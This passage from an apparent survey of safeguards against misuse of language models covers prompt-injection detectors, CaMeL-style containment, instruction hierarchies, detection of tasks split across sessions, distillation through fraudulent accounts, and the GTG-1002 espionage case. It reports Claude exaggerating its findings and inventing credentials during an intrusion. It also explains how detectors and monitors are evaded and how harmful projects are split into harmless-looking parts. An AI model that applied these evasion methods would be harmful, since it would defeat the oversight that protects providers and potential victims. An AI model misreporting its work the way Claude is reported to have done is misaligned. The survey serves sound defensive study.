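The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. That figure may come from a different setting of the thresholds, because sending 8% of average prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. An appendix also gives a different share of prompts sent to Flash at the 8% setting, about 3%.

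The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe, because training another 100 probes and picking the best could produce one with a noticeably different error. The results are good evidence that a provider can get roughly the accuracy of Flash with a small fraction of the compute, but weak evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for the uncertain cases was worse than using Flash at every level of compute, even though the comparison ignored the compute Pro used for reasoning.

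### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier first determines only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares the response with a list of categories, ranging from help with weapons to general scientific explanation, and decides whether the user may see the response. The system runs on all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning versions and checks users' messages and tool calls as well as final answers.

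Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack. A false claim to work at a vaccine laboratory may hide a user's purpose, but the request is still obviously about biology. The topic filter is therefore hard to fool with a cover story, though replacing the names of organisms with recipe names might work. However, the filter also escalates harmless biology requests, such as homework on cell division. The computation the cascade needs then depends on how many requests are about biology, and the reasoning monitor alone has to separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Anthropic's probe tries to detect harm from the start, so it can escalate fewer requests, but this is harder than detecting a topic and it may miss more attacks.

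A topic filter would also save much less compute in cybersecurity, where attacks resemble ordinary programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what it classes as High cyber capability. A filter that escalated everything about code would send most of a coding assistant's traffic to the more compute-intensive monitor.

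Both companies add these detectors to a model that already refuses many harmful requests. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, GPT-5's main reasoning model gave a safe response 92.1% of the time without the monitors, leaving 7.9% for the monitors to catch. If they missed a tenth of those, and their misses were unrelated to the reasons the model had failed, about 0.8% of all the prompts would get through. The real figure could be higher, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the monitors. OpenAI reused the monitors from its earlier ChatGPT agent and relied on that product's tests instead of repeating them for GPT-5.

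Before either system, OpenAI used a reasoning monitor to protect its o3 and o4-mini models. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation, but the simulation did not include users who reword a prompt and retry. OpenAI relied partly on human oversight to handle such retries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes classifiers as an extra layer on top of the model's refusals, but it also describes a way to make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Base rates are a good argument for doing this. If one exchange in 100 from flagged users were an attack, instead of one in 100,000, the illustrative detector's flags would be correct 95% of the time instead of 2%. OpenAI could then accept a higher false positive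 rate for these users and catch more attacks. This works only if the flag on the account is good evidence. If the flag came from the same detector misclassifying a toxicologist's questions, the stricter setting would repeat the mistake.

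## Detecting and containing prompt injection

An injection can be an ordinary request that is wrong only because of who wrote it, so a monitor for harmful content often misses it. Most injection detectors therefore look for an instruction where the application expected data, or for signs that the data has changed what the model is doing.

A prompt injection detector can look for instructions or for changes in the model's behaviour, but neither signal shows who had the authority to give an instruction. If it flags every instruction, it will also flag recipes, expenses policies and a manager's request for figures by Friday. It also can't determine from a change in behaviour whether the user wanted that change.

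### Text classifiers

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify whole requests, each combining the application's prompt with the data. The training set had about 20,000 labelled examples, roughly half of which contained injections. The operator chooses a tolerable false positive rate, which determines the threshold. The table compares the shares of injections caught by PromptShield and Meta's PromptGuard on about 24,000 test requests.

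| False positive rate | PromptShield | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 1.5% |

PromptShield has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998, but it misses more than half of the injections at the strictest setting. At a 0.1% false positive rate, if one request in 10,000 contained an injection, only about 6% of the requests it flagged would contain one.

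Even these results are probably optimistic. Many of the test injections follow the same four handwritten patterns as the training injections, with different linking phrases. The test leaves out optimised strings, tool calls and anything after the first message of a conversation. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should not have done.

A provider that screens all its traffic must also handle ordinary chat, where nearly every message is an instruction. Jacob and colleagues count chat as harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves, and they treat jailbreaks as a separate problem. Adding chat to the classifier's training data reduced false alarms on chat, but at the strictest threshold it also cut the share of injections caught in application requests from 70.9% to 53.7%. An operator that screens only retrieved documents might therefore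 do better with a classifier trained without chat.

Classifiers can also mistake harmless prompts for injections because of their wording. In *InjecGuard* (2024), Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless prompts using words common in injections, and existing detectors' accuracy fell to about 60%, close to guessing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found that fixed patterns instead miss real attacks, catching only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections on three benchmarks.

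### A test instruction with a known answer

Another approach is to let the suspicious text try to hijack a model that has no access to anything important. The service gives a separate detection model a random secret key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the data. If the key is missing from the output, something in the data probably diverted the model:

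flag x if k ∉ g(s ⊕ x)

Here x is the data, k is the key, s is the test instruction and g is the detection model.

An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector because it sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack. Their training alternates between two steps. In the first, a search looks for injections that hijack the served model but still let the detection model repeat the key. The second updates the detection model to minimise

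−(average ℓ on injected data) + β × (average ℓ on clean data)

where ℓ is small when the model outputs the key and β sets the balance between the two goals. Training therefore pushes the model to lose the key when the data contains an injection and to repeat it when the data is clean.

The tests of DataSentinel used 35,700 injected inputs built from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. DataSentinel flagged almost no clean data and missed at most 7% of any kind of attack. The untrained version flagged up to 10% of clean data on some tasks and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. DataSentinel did worse when the attacker wanted the model to do its original task but give a different result, such as a spam filter letting a spam message through. Such an attack can work by changing only the data, so it may contain no instruction that would divert the detection model.

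The clean inputs in these tests were mostly short. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with DataSentinel, tested DataSentinel on long articles and stories, and it flagged every clean one. A model trained to be easily distracted may fail to repeat the key when the text is long.

### Attention and activations

Attention is the mechanism a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a weight of 1 among the tokens available to it. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that simple injections draw some heads away from the user's instruction and towards the injected one. Their detector averages the attention that these heads give the instruction:

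FS = (1/|H|) × Σₕ aₕ(I)

where H is the chosen set of heads and aₕ(I) is the weight that head h gives to instruction I when the model processes the last token of the prompt. The service flags the input if this focus score is below a threshold.

To choose the heads, they used 30 generated sentences, with and without a basic injection. A head qualifies if

μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

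where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction. A head that averages 0.60 on normal text and 0.20 on attacks, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, would qualify because 0.48 is greater than 0.36. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B did. Across five open models and two collections of short prompts, the detector's AUC was 0.97 to 1.00.

Attention Tracker did not transfer to agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on the banking and Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools and some tool results contain injections. The average AUC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Tool results are much longer than the prompts in Attention Tracker's original tests, and the scores for clean and injected results largely overlapped. In one model, 42% of attention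 heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads.

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average with a learned weight, positive or negative, for each head. This raised the AUC to 0.94 when they trained on AgentDojo examples, but only to 0.62–0.65 when they trained on other benchmarks. These figures are rough because there were just 51 AgentDojo samples, but they suggest that an operator needs examples from its own agent. Storing the attention weights also raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for a 2,048-token prompt, even though the method is described as adding almost no overhead. Kawasaki and Lee think a better implementation could avoid much of this increase.

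PIShield detects prompt injections by applying a linear probe to a language model's activations at the last token. It gives the model only the data, without the user's instruction, and flags a text if the estimated probability of an injection is above 50%. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean and 10,000 injected texts and chose the layer that worked best on held-out examples. Middle and later layers worked best. This fits preliminary evidence from Min and colleagues, who used a detector of unusual changes between layers and found that injections disturb the middle layers most.

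Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with earlier detectors on six clean collections and eight collections of attacks.

| Detector | Short clean texts flagged | Long clean texts flagged | Attacks missed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 10–93% | 33–35% | 8.7% | 12 ms |
| PIGuard | 0–3% | 0% | 70.2% | 13 ms |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 10.4% | 753 ms |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 55.3% | 38 ms |
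| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 1.4% | 33 ms |

PIShield's results are the best in the table, but the clean texts came from question-answering and similar tasks, where the data rarely contains instructions. The probe detects instructions in general, and Zou et al. acknowledge that it may flag harmless ones. Its average false positive rate of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on an inbox full of requests from colleagues.

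It is also uncertain how well activation probes transfer to new kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee trained simple probes on one benchmark and tested them on others, and the average AUC was 0.58. Their probes used only the final layer, which Zou and colleagues had found was not the best one, so the result is weak evidence against PIShield.

The MELON detector comes closer to testing whether the user's request or the data caused an action. According to Kawasaki and Lee, it runs each agent step a second time with the user's request hidden. If the model makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the data. This signal doesn't depend on how the injection is worded, but it doubles the computation. It could also flag a legitimate call when the user has asked the agent to follow a document's instructions.

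### Marking untrusted text

An application can usually identify which text came from outside, but the model may fail to. The simplest way to give the model this information is to put delimiters around the outside text and tell the model that everything between them is data. An attacker who can guess the delimiter may imitate it, so it is better to use a random one for each request.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Microsoft researchers, extends this idea. Besides delimiting, it tests marking, which puts a special symbol throughout the outside text, and encoding, which converts the text into a format such as Base64. With marking, an email might read "Your^order^has^shipped". The system prompt explains that text in this form is never an instruction. Every word is then marked as outside text, rather than just the beginning and end of the passage.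 The paper reports that spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to under 2% on the GPT models of the time. Encoding separated outside text from instructions most strongly, but weaker models made mistakes when decoding it.

Google tested a version of the defence for Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, while leaving the email clear enough to summarise. This is less reassuring than the original explanation, because the model may simply fail to recognise the instruction rather than identify where the text came from. For the same reason, the defence would probably work poorly in some languages.

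### Training models to rank sources

A developer can also train the model to give some sources priority when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction-following, which only requires the model to carry out an instruction.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of this ranking. When a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, such as a user asking a travel assistant to answer in Spanish, the model learned to follow both. When the two conflicted, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. The researchers trained the model to ignore any instruction that appeared in web pages or tool results.

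Real agents have more than three sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious. Five levels produce

5 × 4 / 2 = 10

pairs in which one level must override the other, compared with three pairs for three levels, so the training and tests grow quickly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids fixed roles by giving each instruction a number and telling the model that lower numbers win.

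Current models generally give more weight to system and user messages than to tool results. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) attributes this partly to deliberate training and partly to ordinary chat data, where models nearly always obey the system prompt. This makes correct labels essential, because a model will give an attacker's text more weight if the surrounding software labels it as a user message or if the text successfully imitates such a label.

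The ranking is not reliable enough to be the only protection. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls it brittle, but the paper cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Benchmarks can also miss failures that matter for agents. *IH-Benchmark* notes that an earlier test with tool results supplied the tool calls in advance, so the model never had to choose an action that would affect the next step.

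### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead assume, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, that injections will sometimes fool a model. Their system, CaMeL, limits what a fooled model can do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an assistant into two models.

The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. The quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a date or a file name. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against fixed rules before each tool call.

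The assistant that leaked meeting notes to a stranger had been asked only to summarise the day's messages. Under CaMeL, the program for that request would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the result. It would contain no step that searches for notes or sends email. The stranger's text can't add one because the privileged model never receives it.

A fixed plan isn't enough to contain prompt injection when outside text supplies one of the values the plan uses. Suppose the user writes, "Send our supplier the document it asked for this morning."

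1. The privileged model writes a program that finds the supplier's email, extracts the document's name, finds that file and sends it to the supplier.
2. The quarantined model processes the email. A passage in it tricks the model into returning "salary list" instead of "price list".
3. The interpreter finds the salary list and records that only the personnel department may read it.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that every recipient must already have permission to read the attachment. The supplier has no such permission, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user.

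The rule would allow the real price list to be sent if the company had already shared it with the supplier. A system with two models but without this rule would have sent the salary list, because every step in the plan was legitimate.

On AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks across office work, Slack, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version of the paper reported 67%, so better engineering and models can recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

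The guarantee covers only the tool calls an agent makes and the data it passes to them, and it holds only if the interpreter has no faults and the rules are right. An injection can still make the summary false, since a false summary breaks no rule about tools. Damianakis and Psounis also note that such designs don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises using a restricted form of Python for the programs, because features such as dynamic types make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. It suggests a simpler language with bounded loops.

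### Detection or containment

The case for detection is that the agent can keep working as before. Its plan can change with each page it opens, which is often the reason for using an agent at all. But errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent receives 30 tool results and the detector has a 1% false positive rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PromptShield caught only 65.3% of injections. An attacker can also keep trying until one gets through.

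Containment doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so new wording doesn't help the attacker. Its main weakness is tasks whose plan depends on outside text. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to carry out the actions listed in a colleague's email. CaMeL can't produce a complete plan for this without letting the email influence which tools it uses, which the design forbids. Someone also has to write rules that are strict enough to keep data from leaking but loose enough to allow legitimate work. A simple sandbox has the same problem, and its rules are coarser because they only limit which programs and connections the agent can use. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out, an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a confidential file in a plausible message.

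How much a product would lose under a fixed plan depends on its task. An assistant that files invoices follows much the same steps every day, so it would lose little. A research agent that follows links from page to page would lose a lot, but it may not need access to private files or the ability to send email. Containment seems the better choice for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to outsiders. Detectors are more useful for what containment rules can't cover, including false summaries and tasks whose steps have to change partway through.

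### Asking the user

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions. This is useful when it is unclear whether an action is authorized, since the user is usually the person who can authorize it. For the leaked meeting notes, a message such as "Send meeting-notes.pdf to this unknown address?" would probably have been enough to prevent the leak.

Approval works only if users read what they approve. Users who are asked 50 times a day, almost always about something harmless, learn to click yes. If a user properly checks one request in five, confirmation can stop at most about a fifth of the attacks that reach it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this fatigue among users of the company's programming assistant, and reports that restricting the files and network addresses the assistant could reach cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Fixed limits can therefore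 make the remaining requests more noticeable.

The software should show the actual recipient and file in each approval request, because a hijacked model that writes the description may call the leak "sharing notes with the team". Even with these details, a user may not know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a real customer. Some leaks, such as those through automatically loaded images, involve no obvious action to approve.

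### Browser agents in 2026

Browser agents are especially hard to protect because they process pages from strangers and may be logged in to the user's accounts at the time. The safeguards that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described between late 2025 and early 2026 combine most of the methods above.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser against injections found by an automated attacker. The agent asks for confirmation before consequential steps such as purchases and emails, and users can run it without access to their logged-in accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. It limits browsing to cached pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker's server, and turns off some features. OpenAI has said that prompt injection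 is unlikely to ever be fully solved.

Google's design for Chrome is closest to CaMeL. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives information about the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't instruct it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read from and which it may act on during a task, runs an injection classifier, and asks the user before payments, messages and sign-ins. Google launched the agent to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026.

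Anthropic relies more on the model and its classifiers. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) describes training Claude on injections in simulated web pages and scanning outside text before the model acts on it. Users of its Chrome extension grant access site by site and confirm actions such as publishing or buying something. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 with these safeguards reduced attack success to about 1% in an internal test, but said this still left a meaningful risk. The company has since replaced that model.

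None of the three describes fixing the whole plan before the agent opens a page. That would be difficult in a browser, where the agent often can't know which button to press until it sees the page. Google compromises by letting the page influence the plan but having its reviewing model check each resulting action without seeing the page's text. That model can still approve a harmful action that looks consistent with the user's goal, such as buying the right product from a fraudulent seller.

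## Detecting attacks spread over many requests and accounts

All the detectors described so far judge one exchange, one conversation or one agent's task, and some attacks leave little evidence at that scale. A user may reword a request that the model has already refused 40 times. A fraudster may gather the parts of a project in separate chats, and a company copying a model may spread its queries over thousands of accounts. To detect these attacks, a provider has to keep some record of requests, work out which ones belong together and compare them.

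### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

Suppose a school's homework assistant is allowed to explain things and comment on drafts but not to write whole essays. It refuses when a student asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War. Over the next week, in separate chats, he asks for an outline, a sample opening, a paragraph on each main cause and a sample conclusion, then pastes the answers together. The assistant should answer each of these requests, because other students ask the same things for good reasons. A better classifier for single requests wouldn't help, since a classmate who is only stuck on her opening would send the same request for a sample.

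Harmful projects can be divided in the same way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six subtasks each and showed the subtasks to three guard models one at a time. The guards labelled about 97% of them harmless. If each subtask had an independent 3% chance of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a six-part task would be

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

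and one flag would reveal little about the rest of the project.

Dividing a task can also get past the served model's own refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine commercial models two harmful projects, 20 times in each of three forms. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained the whole project, 26% when the parts came in successive messages, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. A run counted as a success if it produced half the items on a checklist, so some successes were far from complete. Dividing the projects made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

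Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found a larger effect on 50 difficult biology questions. GPT-5 refused most of them and answered only 1.3% correctly. A much weaker model got 50.6% right by asking GPT-5 harmless-looking sub-questions and combining the answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the weaker model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

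### Ways of linking requests

The simplest method is a similarity search like AdvGuard's, extended beyond a single session. The service compares the vector of each new request, a, with that of each recent one, b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of refused requests, which are a strong sign that someone is rewording a jailbreak. It also recommends tracking sudden changes in a session's purpose, such as a move from ordinary questions to running code.

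Near-duplicate search works poorly on projects divided into separate requests, because the requests may have little wording in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 22 million parameters, to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same goal. The service uses this model to retrieve related requests from other sessions, and a guard model then judges them together with the new request. The small model found related requests better than much larger general-purpose models did.

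A provider can also keep a running score for each account, but averaging the scores of its requests would hide a few suspicious ones among many harmless ones, just as averaging hides a short attack in a long prompt. Adding up the scores would penalize heavy users. An attacker with 10 requests scored 0.6 for suspicion and 390 scored 0.05 would total 25.5, while an innocent programmer with 4,000 requests scored 0.05 each would total 200.

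Brown and colleagues avoid this by keeping only each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and having a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for judging single requests to 0.86 for judging users. With a smaller guard model trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so seeing the history is most useful to a model that can reason about it. The method needs one extra model call per request, and it was still much less precise when an attacker's history contained many harmless requests.

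To find coordinated accounts, the provider has to compare traffic from different users. A typical system works in four steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. The system converts the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones, whichever accounts they came from.
3. It looks for unusual groups, such as hundreds of new accounts with the same narrow request.
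4. A stronger model or a person examines those groups and decides whether to open the underlying conversations.

This review can happen hours after the requests, so it can use a slower model and much more context than a check that must finish before the user gets an answer. It can still stop a long project before the attacker has all the parts.

### Experiments on divided tasks

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a list of what each user has obtained instead of a suspicion score. Experts first break each known attack into its components. After every session, a language model examines only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system then combines the sessions with a logical OR:

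V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

For the homework assistant, the components might be an outline, an opening, a body and a conclusion. Sessions marked (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0) combine to (1,1,1,0), or three of the four components. The second sample opening adds nothing because that component is already counted, and unrelated chats would add nothing however many there were. The system flags the user when the share of components covered reaches a chosen threshold.

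Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 user histories, about half of them attacks. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Detector | What it judges | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compression | The 20 messages most similar to known attack components | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | Components obtained in all sessions | 75.0% | about 95% |

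These rates are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, in which the detectors caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks. The gain from looking across sessions is therefore convincing, but Magnet's lead over the compression detector is only five attacks and could be chance. When the researchers filled the history with copies of one session, Magnet's detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the compression detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

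Magnet's high precision would drop sharply in real traffic. Its results imply about six false alarms among the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. At that rate, if one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, only about 0.2% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The real false alarm rate might be lower, because some of the histories counted as harmless were failed attacks.

Isak and Dressman describe Magnet's token use as moderate, but a language model must still process the output of every session. A cascade is hard to use here because the important sessions look harmless, so a lightweight harm detector would discard them. A topic filter would probably discard fewer. Magnet also covers only attacks that experts have already broken into components, and the test included only two kinds of attack.

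Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied when a monitor raises its alarm. They used about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts, including divided tasks and prompt injections, and marked a window in each attack, from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the attacker's goal. The table gives results for Gemma 4 as the monitor, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

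| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks flagged | First flag inside the window | AUC on injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 |
| The intent of the whole history | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 |
| The agent's latest action, given the history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 |

Judging overall intent worked well on divided tasks but was no better than guessing on injections. Judging the agent's actions worked on both. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. An early flag still stops an attack, so the low figures in the third column somewhat understate the monitors' value. But an early flag gives a reviewer weaker evidence against the user, and a 10% false positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking. A single Gemma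 model wrote all the agents' responses and simulated their tools, so real transcripts might be harder to judge.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For a question x and the teacher's answer y, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log P_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Unlike the attack that measures a model's width, this needs only ordinary text. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it against the provider's terms, and a request for a worked solution to a coding problem looks the same either way.

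In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
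| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

That averages about 690 exchanges per account, or fewer than eight a day if spread over three months, so a limit on each account would have caught few accounts. The accounts stood out as a group. Anthropic reports synchronised timing, shared payment methods and thousands of variations of the same prompts, all aimed at a few valuable skills. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

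Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The traffic came partly through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

The signals are plausible, but Anthropic published no logs that outsiders could check, and its post includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places the accusation in a longer dispute about how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the use of fraudulent accounts makes this case less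 ambiguous than distillation by a paying customer would be.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that most extraction defences in use still analyse one account at a time, and warns that innocent users can look coordinated, as students with the same assignment would. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a whole window of mixed traffic with past harmless traffic. This can reveal copying even when no account stands out, but the provider then has to find the accounts responsible.

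### The GTG-1002 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of skilled attackers divided a task into parts. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

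The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and kept the overall plan outside the model. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps.

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity lasted so long. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Speed alone is weak evidence, since legitimate coding agents also work faster than people, but sustained activity against many outside organisations is harder to explain as legitimate use. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and informed affected organisations and the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers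 and began work on earlier detection. The case shows that monitoring over time can catch attacks that checks on single requests miss, although Anthropic detected this one after some intrusions had succeeded.

When the account appeared, some outside security researchers objected that it contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could check. They also questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Anthropic itself says that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials. These doubts concern the claimed autonomy and the link to China more than whether Anthropic found and banned a group of abusive accounts. Such findings are now common. Malpedia, a public malware library, lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

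### When the provider can't tell who is asking

Every method that links requests depends on grouping them correctly. A shared account makes this hard. Suppose a detector looks for four components, and an ordinary user has an independent 2% chance of having obtained each one for innocent reasons. The chance that one user has all four is about one in six million. For 200 people behind one account, the chance that they have all four between them is

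(1 − 0.98²⁰⁰)⁴ ≈ 93%

An airline's customers may all reach the model through the airline's API key, so their requests appear to come from one account. The airline can help the provider tell customers apart by sending a pseudonymous identifier for each one, but the provider then has to trust the airline to assign the identifiers honestly.

New identities cause the opposite error, because they divide one attacker's history among several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated the best possible defence when attackers' requests are indistinguishable from harmless requests for the same thing. With one attempt per part, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

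ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Their main test had 91 tasks made of 365 parts. If harmless users also request each part once, stopping every task means blocking one part of each, so D is 91. A provider willing to block 1% of the harmless requests can block 3.65 of them on average, which leaves an attack success rate of 96%.

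Sun and colleagues then tested actual detectors, allowing them to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the best detector let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A hypothetical detector that knew which answers would be combined stopped every attack without blocking anyone else, so the actual detectors lacked information about who was asking rather than about what they asked for.

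Defence became much easier when harmless users kept recognisable accounts and attackers used new ones. Blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests then stopped every first attempt, but the calculated attack success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The study used synthetic programming projects and assumed that identities could not be linked. Real attackers may be easier to link, since the accounts in Anthropic's distillation case shared payment methods and timing.

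Privacy limits how much a provider can link. A history detailed enough to reveal a divided project also reveals an innocent user's illnesses, debts and business plans, and some false alarms lead a stranger to read them. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, but it has no stored text to compare with later exchanges. A list of components like Magnet's is much smaller than a transcript, but a record that someone has obtained part of a weapon is still sensitive, and a contract may forbid keeping it.

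One company's logs can't reveal a project whose parts went to several providers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, which helps them recognise the same network addresses or payment cards. Sharing customers' conversations to find divided projects would be far more intrusive, and it still wouldn't reveal parts the attacker gets from an open model on a private computer.

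### Identity checks and tiered access

A provider can make new identities more expensive by requiring a payment card, a phone number or an official document. If each false identity cost $50, the 24,000 accounts in the distillation case would have cost $1.2 million, while six accounts for an attack split into six parts would cost $300. Price therefore deters large-scale copying much more than it deters a small divided attack. To prevent the small attack, the provider needs a check that makes it hard for one person to have several accounts.

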